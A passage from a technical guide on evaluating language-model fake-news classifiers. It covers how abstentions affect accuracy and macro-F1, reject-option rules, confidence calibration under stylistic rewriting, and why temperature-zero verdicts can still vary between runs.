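For B, the limits are 70% and 90%. The gap between them equals the share of items without a verdict, so it shows how much the choice of rule could matter. The gap is 0.6 points for the five refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 points for Phi-4 in the experiment by Chalehchaleh's group, and 43 points for GPT-4o in the one by Saju's group. A's 80% lies between B's limits, so the counts alone can't show which model would be more accurate if both had to answer everything. B would be more accurate if it got more than half of its 200 missing items right.

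The same approach works for macro-F1. B's score can range from 0.697, if every missing item is wrong, to 0.90, if every missing item is right.

Several measures take abstentions into account explicitly. They come from research on selective prediction, which *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) describes as the study of the trade-off between answering more examples and making fewer mistakes on those answered. The last column of this table is for a model that never gives a verdict:

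| Measure | Definition | A | B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Items with a verdict / all items | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy | Right verdicts / items with a verdict | 80% | 87.5% | Undefined |
| Raw accuracy | Right verdicts / all items | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | (Right verdicts + abstentions) / all items | 80% | 90% | 100% |

Raw accuracy is coverage multiplied by selective accuracy. It is the lower limit from the formula above, and abstention-friendly accuracy is the upper limit. Raw accuracy favours models that guess, since a guess can only raise it, while abstention-friendly accuracy favours models that abstain, since an abstention can never lower it. Selective accuracy lies between them but is easy to inflate. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) points out that a model that almost always abstains could score highly on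 it. For example, a model that gave one verdict in 1,000 items, and got it right, would score 100%. None of the three measures is informative unless coverage is reported with it.

Qazi and colleagues call coverage the "certainty rate". Mirza and colleagues use the same term for a slightly different measure. They put each statement to the model five times and counted the verdict as certain only if at least three answers were "true" or at least three were "false". A statement with two answers of "true", two of "false" and one of "unclear" would be uncertain, even though four of the five answers were verdicts. Their measure therefore increases with the model's consistency as well as with how often it gives a verdict, so the two groups' certainty rates can't be compared.

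The results of Qazi's group show how strongly the choice of measure can favour one kind of model. GPT-4o, which often hedged, reached a selective accuracy of up to 89%. The much smaller Llama 2 7B, which seldom did, reached only about 60%. Combining these figures with the shares of claims that received a definite verdict gives a rough guide, although they may come from different prompts:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
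|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts, share of all claims | about 36% | about 53% |
| Wrong verdicts | about 4% | about 35% |
| No definite verdict | about 60% | about 12% |

The small model has much higher raw accuracy but also gives about eight times as many wrong verdicts, so few editors would prefer it. Prompting the smaller models to act as professional fact-checkers had a similarly mixed effect. It raised their selective accuracy but lowered their abstention-friendly accuracy, because many of the extra verdicts were wrong.

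An evaluator can make the trade-off explicit by penalising wrong verdicts. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) criticises evaluations that assume a model should always respond, and recommends reporting results at more than one level of risk. If a right verdict in the example earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong verdict loses $k$ points, A scores $800-200k$ and B scores $700-100k$. They tie when $k$ is 1. B is the better model if a wrong verdict does more harm than a right one does good, and A is better if it does less.

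### Did GPT-4 get worse between March and June 2023?

Mirza and colleagues concluded that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was less accurate than the March version. The models are long out of date, but the study is still a good test of the scoring rules because the group published how many true and false statements each model called "unclear". The main test used 300 statements from before the models' training data ended. Half were true, taken from well-regarded newspapers, and half were false, taken from fact-checks by the news agency AFP. These figures follow from the published counts:

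| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 245 | 224 | 202 |
| Wrong | 27 | 22 | 32 |
| Unclear, true statements | 9 | 42 | 9 |
| Unclear, false statements | 19 | 12 | 57 |
| Raw accuracy | 81.7% | 74.7% | 67.3% |
| Selective accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 91.0% | 92.7% | 89.3% |

The group counted "unclear" answers as wrong, which put the March version of GPT-4 seven points ahead of the June version. Dropping those statements would have put the June version one point ahead, a difference too small to mean anything with fewer than 300 statements. The June version clearly abstained more often, but whether it was also worse at telling true from false depends on how it would have labeled the 54 statements it called unclear.

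Evaluators also can't assume that abstentions always fall mostly in the same class. GPT-3.5 and the March version of GPT-4 were mostly unclear about false statements, while the June version of GPT-4 was mostly unclear about true ones.

Mirza's group also published two seemingly contradictory F1 scores for each model. For the March version of GPT-3.5, the same answers yield 48.38% and 89.81%. The lower score averages the F1 of three classes, including the empty "unclear" class. The higher score is the F1 of the "true" class alone, calculated only on statements that received a verdict. The same two calculations reproduce the published scores for the other versions to the second decimal. For the March version, a macro-F1 over two classes, with "unclear" counted as a missed item, would be 72.6%.

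The group ran the test again with only "true" and "false" allowed. They report that GPT-3.5's F1 was 59.26% on the statements it had previously called unclear, against 89.81% on the rest, and conclude that forcing a decision brings no gain. However, the comparison sets hard statements against easy ones, and the F1 of the "true" class is a poor measure for the previously unclear statements because only 9 of the 66 were true. If all 66 received a verdict, an F1 of 59.26% is possible only if the model recognised 8 of the 9 true statements and called 10 of the 57 false ones true. It would then have been right on 55 of the 66, or 83%, nearly as good as its 86% on the statements it had not called unclear.

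By the same reasoning, the March version of GPT-4 got 24 out of 28 right and the June version got 35 out of 54. Adding these forced verdicts to the unforced ones gives overall accuracies of about 90% for March, 86% for June and 86% for GPT-3.5. So the March version of GPT-4 was probably better, but by about three points rather than seven. Counting "unclear" as wrong also made GPT-3.5 look 18 points less accurate than it was when it had to choose.

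### Checking a published macro-F1

Few papers publish enough counts for this kind of reconstruction, but when a paper reports both accuracy and macro-F1 for a two-class task, readers can at least check whether the two figures are compatible.

Suppose that every item receives one of the two labels. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $e=1-a$ the share of wrong verdicts. Let $t$ be the share of all items that are fake and correctly labelled, so that $a-t$ is the share that are real and correctly labelled. Every wrong verdict is a missed item for one class and a false alarm for the other, so $e$ appears in full in both F1 scores:

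$$F1_{\text{fake}}=\frac{2t}{2t+e},\qquad F1_{\text{real}}=\frac{2(a-t)}{2(a-t)+e}$$

Each score rises with the number of right verdicts in its class, but by less and less. For a given accuracy, the average is therefore highest when the right verdicts are divided equally between the classes and lowest when they all belong to one class. With an equal division, both scores equal $a$. With all of them in one class, as Vicuna's results on FND23 suggested, the scores are $2a/(1+a)$ and zero. It follows that

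$$\frac{a}{1+a}\;\le\;\text{macro-F1}\;\le\;a$$

The limits also hold if the evaluator calculates both measures only on items that received a verdict. If abstentions count as missed items, only the lower limit holds. B, for example, violates the upper limit with a macro-F1 of 0.774 and an accuracy of 70%.

*ZoFia* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fail this check. In the ZoFia system, several language-model agents search the web and debate whether a news item is true. To show how much this adds, Wu, Jiang and colleagues also tested three language models on their own, without retrieval, on versions of the PolitiFact and GossipCop datasets. They state that their F1 is a macro-F1.

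| Model alone | Dataset | Accuracy | Lowest possible macro-F1 | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | PolitiFact | 78.99 | 44.13 | 40.24 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | GossipCop | 61.03 | 37.90 | 28.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PolitiFact | 73.58 | 42.39 | 41.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GossipCop | 66.73 | 40.02 | 33.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | PolitiFact | 76.57 | 43.37 | 43.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | GossipCop | 63.82 | 38.96 | 32.45 |

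All six scores are below the minimum, although Qwen3-32B's PolitiFact score is only about a hundredth of a point below it. So they can't be ordinary two-class macro-F1 scores computed from the same answers as the accuracy figures.

The figures might have an innocent explanation. They might be the F1 of one class, which can be as low as zero at almost any accuracy. Or the models might sometimes have given no verdict, and the software might have averaged in an empty third class, as it evidently did for Mirza's group. Each of the six scores, taken alone, is compatible with either explanation.

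Neither explanation fully fits PolitiFact, though, if all the methods were tested on the same items. At 78.99% accuracy, a single class can have an F1 of 40.24 only if it makes up no more than 28% of the dataset, and the empty-class explanation requires an even smaller class. But the full ZoFia system with GPT-4o-mini scored 75.28% accuracy and an F1 of 75.19, which are so close that, if the F1 is a macro-F1, each class must make up at least about 35% of the items. Perhaps the group scored the models without ZoFia on different items or with different software.

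The accuracy figures are the safer basis for comparison until someone recomputes the scores from the raw answers. On PolitiFact, ZoFia raised DeepSeek-v3's accuracy by 12.5 points but its reported F1 by almost 48. Much of the F1 gain could come from how the baseline was scored.

A pair of figures can also pass the check and still mislead. Mirza's group published a figure of 48.38% for GPT-3.5, which is above the minimum of 40.2% for the model's accuracy even though it includes an empty class.

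### What to report

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish for each model is the two-by-three table at the start of this section's example. It gives, for fake and real items separately, the number labelled "fake", the number labelled "real" and the number without a verdict. Every score in this discussion can be calculated from these six numbers, except those that depend on a retry. It would also help to divide the items without a verdict into refusals, expressions of doubt and technical failures.

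If a paper has space only for summary scores, it should report coverage first, separately for fake and real items. B's overall coverage was 80%, for example, but it gave verdicts on 90% of the fake items and only 70% of the real ones. The paper should then report accuracy under at least two rules. Raw and selective accuracy are a good pair because a reader can calculate the upper limit from them. When several models are compared, it also helps to report their selective accuracy on the items they all answered, as Qazi's group did.

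Papers that report macro-F1 need to state which classes they averaged and whether they counted an abstention as a missed item, treated it as the opposite verdict or excluded it. Reporting the F1 of each class as well lets readers check the average. *FactGuard* does this in one of its analyses, which gives accuracy, macro-F1 and separate F1 scores for real and fake news.

Precision and recall for each class are better still, because readers can use them to find missing verdicts that the text doesn't mention. Multiplying a class's recall by its number of items gives the number of correct verdicts, and dividing that by the precision gives the number of times the model used the label. For B, with abstentions counted as missed items, recall for "fake" is 80% and precision is 88.9%, which means 400 correct verdicts out of 450 uses of the label. For "real", recall is 60% and precision is 85.7%,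 or 300 out of 350. The two labels account for 800 of the 1,000 items, so 200 had no verdict. Dell'Oglio's group publish precision and recall by class for most of their experiments, so readers can try this calculation on their results even without a stated rule for unusable answers.

Evaluators should also choose the rule before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could drop B's abstentions to favor B or count them as errors to favor A, and defend either choice as normal practice.

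## When should the classifier be allowed to say it does not know?

A classifier should withhold a verdict when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the burden of leaving the item to someone else. A newsroom or platform can judge for itself how harmful each kind of mistake is and how much work a human check takes. But it has to rely on the model to estimate the chance that a particular verdict is wrong, and that estimate is less reliable. A model's confidence often helps to identify its riskier verdicts, but models are overconfident on average. In one test, three small models remained confident on rewritten articles even though they got about half of them wrong, or more.

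### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, an abstention costs $c$ and a right verdict costs nothing. If the more likely label has a probability $q$ of being right, giving that label costs $1-q$ on average. The classifier should therefore answer only if

$$q \ge 1-c$$

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error ($c = 0.2$), the classifier should answer when it is at least 80% sure. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, it should always answer, because the more likely of two labels is at least 50% likely. Giving one point for a right verdict and taking away $k$ points for a wrong one leads to the same rule with a threshold of $k/(1+k)$, so $k = 4$ also gives 80%.

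The rule doesn't need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that once the probability is known to be above 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in the confidence matter only when they move an item across the threshold.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

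Wrongly flagging a real story often does more harm than missing a fake one. In an invented example, a false positive costs 5, a missed fake costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that an item is fake, labelling it "fake" costs $5(1-p)$ on average and labelling it "real" costs $p$:

| Probability of fake | Cost of "fake" | Cost of "real" | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
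|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | "Real" |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Review |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | "Fake" |

Labelling an item "fake" has an expected loss no higher than that of a review when $5(1-p)\le 0.5$, so the probability $p$ that the item is fake must be at least 0.9. Labelling it "real" meets the same condition when $p\le 0.5$, so the classifier need only be 50% sure that the item is real. It should refer items with $p$ between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person.

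Without reviewers, the classifier should choose "fake" when the probability of that label is above 5/6 (about 0.83), where both labels have the same expected cost. That cost is also 5/6, the highest expected cost of the better label at any probability, so a review that costs more is never worthwhile. The example assumes that reviewers are always right; if they aren't, the expected cost of their mistakes should be added to the cost of a review.

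The probability also has to reflect how common fake items are where the classifier is used. Suppose that a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on a test set with equal numbers of fake and real items. On a feed where 5% of items are fake, the odds are 19 times lower and the probability falls to 32%, provided that fake and real items otherwise look the same as in the test. The choice with the lowest expected loss then changes from "fake" to "real". A "fake" label on that feed would require a probability of at least 0.994 on the test set's scale.

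Chow's rule is optimal only with the true probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody has these in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a fake-news classifier, it is probably safer to choose the two thresholds by testing them on labelled items than to calculate them from the error costs and assume the model's probabilities are accurate.

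### The risk–coverage curve

An editor may be unable to put a number on the harm of a wrong flag but still know how many errors are acceptable, or how many items the staff can review. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove that the best strategy has the same form whether the editor starts from an estimate of harm, an error limit or a review limit. The classifier should answer when the expected loss from its verdict is below a cut-off and abstain when it is above. Only the position of the cut-off depends on the starting point.

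A risk–coverage curve shows the options. The evaluator sorts the items from most to least confident and calculates the error rate at each level of coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict. Model A in the earlier scoring example labelled all 1,000 items and got 200 wrong. Suppose that its mistakes were distributed like this:

| Coverage, most confident items first | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
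|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| 40% | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| 60% | 48 of 600 | 8% |
| 80% | 104 of 800 | 13% |
| 100% | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |

Model A had an error rate of 20% and Model B had 12.5%, but B abstained on a fifth of the items. If A could also skip the fifth it was least confident about, the two error rates would be almost the same.

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve of error rate against coverage would be flat at 20%. Researchers often summarise a curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, but an editor who can review a fifth of the items only needs the error rate at 80% coverage. The low-coverage end is noisy, since six errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

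The curve depends only on the order of the items. A model might report 99% confidence on verdicts that are right 85% of the time, and 95% on verdicts that are right 60% of the time. Its ranking would be useful, but Chow's rule with a threshold of 80% would accept every verdict.

### Where the confidence comes from

The label's probability is the most convenient measure if the model makes it available, because a single run gives each item a number fine enough to draw the whole curve. But if the software has masked all the other tokens, the number no longer shows how likely the model was to abstain. Qazi and colleagues also note that token probabilities work poorly for free-text answers, because many wordings can express the same verdict. If a model reasons before it answers, the label's probability is probably close to 1 whenever the reasoning has reached a conclusion, however weak the argument.

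Any model can state a confidence score, but the scores are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 Lenz Research study by Jordanov and colleagues, five frontier models graded users' claims and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. Overall, 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave one of these ratings on 96% of the claims and Claude Fable 5 on 50%, with Claude Opus 4.8 replacing Fable on 142 claims. A rule that sent every verdict rated below 9 to a person would refer 4% of Gemini's verdicts and half of Claude's. Gemini also rated 24 verdicts 1 and none from 2 to 7. All 24 were outright "True" or "False", so it may sometimes have reversed the scale.

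Scores from several models together may be more useful. When all five gave a rating of 9 or 10, their verdicts were two or more grades apart on only 3% of claims, compared with 54% when at least one gave 6 or less. However, the study had no correct labels to check the verdicts against, and the models could search the web, so it doesn't show how often a closed-book verdict with a rating of 9 is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current commercial models were overconfident on average on tasks with known answers.

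Agreement across repeated runs can be measured without token probabilities or a stated score. A program can classify an item ten times at a temperature above zero and count how often the answer is "fake". For one-word answers, this only estimates the label's probability, and it takes many runs to do so precisely. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate from ten runs has a standard error of about 0.14. Repetition could reveal more when the model reasons before answering, since the runs may follow different arguments. But a model that has learned a false claim as fact may repeat it every time, so a verdict that is stable across runs can still be wrong.

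An explicit "unsure" label is the easiest form of abstention to use, but the model sets the threshold, and the evaluator gets only one point on the risk–coverage curve. Models may also need to be told that they can abstain. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave Qwen3 reasoning models questions in maths, history and science, some of which lacked necessary information. Qwen3-4B abstained on only 47% of the unanswerable ones. Its reasoning often identified the gap and then filled it with an invented assumption. Adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't, raised the figure to 75%, and raised Qwen3-8B's from 48% to 79%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by about two points at most. The gain may be smaller for news, where the missing information is usually outside the text and a model may not detect that anything is missing.

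### GPT-4 and statements without context

The most detailed test of an "unsure" option on political statements is from 2023, and the model is long out of date. Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer 0 for false, 1 for true, or 0.5 if it was uncertain or the statement lacked context. They used LIAR-New, in which three annotators had sorted every statement into one of three groups:

- Possible: the claim is clear, or any missing context doesn't make it difficult to judge.
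- Hard: important context is missing, but judging the claim might still be possible.
- Impossible: the missing context can't be recovered, or the statement makes no claim. Their example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator.

| | Statements | Answered 0.5 | Accuracy when forced to choose | Accuracy on verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 927 | 27% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
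| Hard | 581 | 61% | 74.0% | 86.5% |
| Impossible | 449 | 68% | 71.0% | 91.4% |
| All | 1,957 | 46% | 81.2% | 92.3% |

The shares are approximate because the tests left out 27 of the oldest statements. GPT-4 mostly abstained when it should have, but it gave verdicts on about 140 Impossible statements.

If GPT-4 would have given the same verdicts under both prompts on the statements it didn't skip, the 906 abstentions that improved its accuracy removed about 280 wrong verdicts and 620 right ones. Under Chow's weighting of abstentions and errors, this is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about 0.31 times as bad as an error.

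The accuracy figures also overstate GPT-4's performance, because about 85% of the statements in LIAR-New count as fake. A program that labelled everything "fake" would have beaten the 81.2% GPT-4 scored when forced to answer. Macro-F1 rose only from 68.8 to 76.8. GPT-4 can't have reached 91.4% on the Impossible statements by assessing the claims properly, and it probably benefited from most of them being false.

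On the older LIAR test set, the same prompt raised accuracy from 66.5% to 82.2%, but GPT-4 abstained on 914 statements, nearly three quarters of the total. An editor would probably find that too many to send for human review.

Pelrine and colleagues tried a less drastic option. They asked GPT-4 to rate truthfulness from 0 to 100 and discarded only the statements it rated 49 to 51, which raised accuracy on LIAR-New from 71.3% to 81.1% and macro-F1 from 60.5 to 64.3. The raw score was not a probability, since the best cut-off on LIAR was 71 rather than 50. They therefore used Platt scaling, which converts scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. After this, GPT-4's confidence differed from its accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. Anyone with a few hundred labelled items can do the same, although the classifier then depends on labelled data for its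 thresholds.

### The "confidence paradox"

Qazi and colleagues compared nine models on 5,000 claims, and their results seem to show that the least accurate models are the most confident. On claims in Portuguese, Llama 2 7B gave a definite verdict 82% of the time, and 63% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4 gave a definite verdict only 27% of the time, but 81% of its verdicts were right. The researchers call this a confidence paradox and compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability while skilled people underestimate theirs.

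But "confidence" in this study means coverage, which the group chose because it considered models' stated scores too badly calibrated and token probabilities unsuitable for free text. Coverage measures how readily a model answers, not how sure it is or whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model would also give few verdicts if it answered only when it was 90% sure. The results are therefore good evidence that the small models answered too readily, but they don't show that the large ones underestimated their own accuracy.

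A model can answer more often without making as many mistakes as Llama. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, gave a definite verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those, so it was wrong on about 12% of all claims. Qazi and colleagues tested it only with their fact-checker prompt. It cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims in November 2024, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o.

Abstention rates also varied by region. The larger models other than o1-preview had 22% to 28% lower coverage on claims about the Global South than on claims about the Global North. GPT-4o's selective accuracy, its accuracy on the claims it did judge, was 3.9% lower for the Global South, but this difference was not statistically significant. A system that refers uncertain items to people would therefore create more work for fact-checkers in the Global South, who often have fewer resources.

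### When accuracy falls and confidence doesn't

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in band $m$ and $n$ is the total. An ECE of zero means that confidence matches accuracy in every band.

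Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested whether models stay calibrated when an article's style changes. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether articles were real or fake, randomly assigned the two answers to the letters A and B, and took the probability of the chosen token as the model's confidence. The articles came from the PolitiFact and GossipCop parts of FakeNewsNet and from LUN, another news collection. For the attack, they used versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, in which fake articles imitated CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones imitated the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. This made four test sets for each collection.

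These are the results on LUN, with the rewritten articles averaged over the four sets:

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, original | ECE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.9% | 48.6% | 0.016 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 53.3% | 0.070 | 0.403 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.3% | 50.6% | 0.048 | 0.302 |

Across all nine combinations of model and collection, accuracy fell to 0.56 to 0.69 times its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On the most damaging of the four sets, every model did worse than guessing, with accuracy between 31% and 41%.

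Singh and colleagues describe confidence as staying near 0.95, but that can't be the average for all the final answers. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama's average confidence on the rewritten LUN articles was at most about 82% (48.6% + 33.5%). On the originals, it was at least 85%. Llama's confidence therefore fell, but probably by only a few points, while its accuracy fell by 38 points. With a threshold of 80%, a system would probably still have published many of the wrong verdicts.

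In a separate comparison, neutral or objective rewrites changed ECE by −0.03 to +0.10, whereas sensational or emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. This suggests that tabloid versions of real news caused much of the decline in performance. Llama's results on LUN also suggest this, since its accuracy was about 37% when the real articles imitated the *National Enquirer* and 59% when they imitated *The Sun*. But Singh and colleagues did not report results for real and fake articles separately, so it isn't certain which class the errors came from.

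They acknowledge other limits. GPT-3.5 produced all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may resemble one another more than a human tabloid's would. The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles. There was no control task, such as identifying the topic of the same rewritten articles, so the models may simply have struggled with unusual text of any kind. The models are also small, date from 2023 and 2024, and had to answer without reasoning. The results are still a good reason not to rely on confidence alone where people may have rewritten stories to fool the classifier.

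### What "unsure" does to readers

Chow's rule treats an abstention as a fixed cost, but if readers see the word "unsure", the cost depends on how they respond. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied this with ChatGPT 3.5 and 40 political headlines:

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
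| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Prompts that forced ChatGPT to choose between true and false did not improve its overall accuracy, so its abstentions were not replacing many correct verdicts, at least for this old model.

The group then ran an experiment with 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's assessments or could choose to reveal them, and another group saw fact checks written by people. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

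Among participants who were automatically shown ChatGPT's assessments, belief in true headlines it had labeled false was 12.8 percentage points lower than among those who saw only the headlines. Belief in false headlines it had labeled unsure was 9.1 points higher, and willingness to share them was 9.8 points higher. People may have taken "unsure" as a sign that a story could well be true. The findings on false headlines labeled unsure come from only two headlines, so they might not apply to others.

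Overall, ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Fact checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in the true ones. A classifier that abstains mainly on true stories could therefore be useful if a person then checks those stories, but showing readers the word "unsure" is a poor substitute for that check.

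## Does temperature zero give the same verdict every time?

Temperature zero does not reliably give the same verdict every time, at least with a hosted model. It removes the random draw from decoding, but the model's probabilities can still shift slightly between runs. If "fake" and "real" are almost tied, a small shift changes the label. Most one-word verdicts probably repeat. But when Lai reran 249 genuine articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, using the same prompt at temperature zero, the model called 94 of them real.

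### How rounding can decide a verdict

In theory, greedy decoding is deterministic because the same prompt always gives the same logits. In practice, a logit comes from very long sums, and a computer rounds as it adds, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

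An invented example shows how this could flip a label. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, the logit of "real" is 12.4, and the logit of "fake" is the sum of 12.3 and four terms of 0.04 each.

| Order of addition | Logit of "fake" | Logit of "real" | Greedy verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with 12.3, then add each 0.04 | 12.3 | 12.4 | "Real" |
| Add the four small terms first, then 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.4 | "Fake" |

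In the first row, 12.3 plus 0.04 is 12.34, which rounds back to 12.3, so adding the four small terms one at a time leaves the total unchanged. In the second row, the small terms add up to 0.16 first, and adding 12.3 gives 12.46, which rounds to 12.5. Real hardware loses much less in rounding, so the two labels' scores have to be much closer for the order of addition to change the verdict.

When "fake" and "real" are the only candidates, softmax depends only on the gap between their logits:

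$$p_{\text{fake}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{fake}}-z_{\text{real}})}}$$

In the example, the probability of "fake" is 47.5% with one order and 52.5% with the other. Both are close to even, but greedy decoding outputs only the more probable label, so the user sees opposite verdicts.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured such shifts directly. They gave general-knowledge questions to four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times per setting, while the same processor handled other questions. The logits varied by similar amounts regardless of the probability, but the probabilities varied most between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. This follows from the formula, since a change of 0.02 in the gap moves a probability of 50% by half a percentage point but one of 99% by only a fiftieth of a point.

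For about 90% of the recorded token probabilities, the highest and lowest values in 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. The difference reached 5% for only about 1% of them. Variation grew with the number of questions processed together, but was similar across all four models and four kinds of processor.

Greedy verdicts flip mainly when the two labels are almost tied, a narrower range than the 0.2 to 0.8 in which probabilities move most. With two labels, a verdict at 70% has a lead of 0.85 in the logits, which rounding will very rarely overturn, while a verdict at 50.1% has a lead of only 0.004. If the model's probabilities are available, an evaluator can therefore find most of the fragile one-word verdicts from a single run by listing the near-ties.

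### Why the order changes between runs

When a language model generates text, the programs running on the graphics processor add up results in a fixed order for any given size of job, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results down to the last bit. Many engineers used to blame parallel processing for varying output, because a processor doing thousands of calculations at once could get a different sum each time if it added the results in whatever order they finished.

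A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is at that moment. A verdict on a celebrity story could therefore depend on how many other people were using the model, although the content of their requests doesn't affect the answer.

To measure this effect, the company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After such a split, each response builds on different words, so the texts diverge further. Runs can diverge at only one or a few tokens in a one-word verdict, but at many more when the verdict follows several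 hundred tokens of reasoning.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that prompt caching, like batch size, can change a model's answers, even when a server handles one request at a time. The server stores its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt starts the same way. It then computes only the rest, which changes how many tokens it processes in one pass. This could easily affect fake-news evaluations, since every prompt usually starts with the same instructions. In a 1,000-item test, the first item might run without the cache and the other 999 with it.

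Many large models also route each token to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding difference can send the token to the other one, which changes the logits more than rounding alone would. But routing doesn't necessarily add randomness. Qwen3-235B uses experts, and all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical once the company had made the arithmetic independent of batch size.

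A vendor can also replace the model. Mirza and colleagues could compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 because both had dated names. OpenAI still offers some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but the default version of GPT-6 Astra is called "gpt-6-astra", so users couldn't tell from the name if OpenAI changed the model behind it. OpenAI also retires dated versions. It plans to shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, after which nobody will be able to rerun its verdicts.

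### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Anyone who runs an open model can avoid the batch problem by processing one item at a time, but this wastes most of the processor's capacity. The alternative is batch-invariant computation, which adds up each token's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, now offer it.

Batch-invariant computation is slower. In a timing test by Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen model took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with it, compared with 26 seconds normally. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang's version. The overhead may be higher for evaluations that reuse a prompt, because SGLang's developers measured its speed with the cache switched off, according to *Same Request, Different Answer*.

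Batch-invariant computation also slows down requests that don't need it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower method and speed fell to 415 tokens a second. Their system generates text the fast way, then recalculates it in blocks of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests never had to go back. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches to control their shape, and produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant computation in the same time.

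Even running at half speed is a minor nuisance for a researcher with a few thousand news items, but a customer of a hosted model can't switch any of this on unless the vendor offers it. It also doesn't improve accuracy. In the three-digit example, a fixed order of addition would give the same label every time, but "real" and "fake" would still be almost tied.

### Temperature and seed settings

Some current models don't let the user request greedy decoding. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who had set the temperature to 0.2 quotes the resulting error: "Only the default (1) value is supported." The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand and comes from APIYI, a company that resells access to OpenAI's models and tells customers to remove the temperature setting when they switch to Astra.

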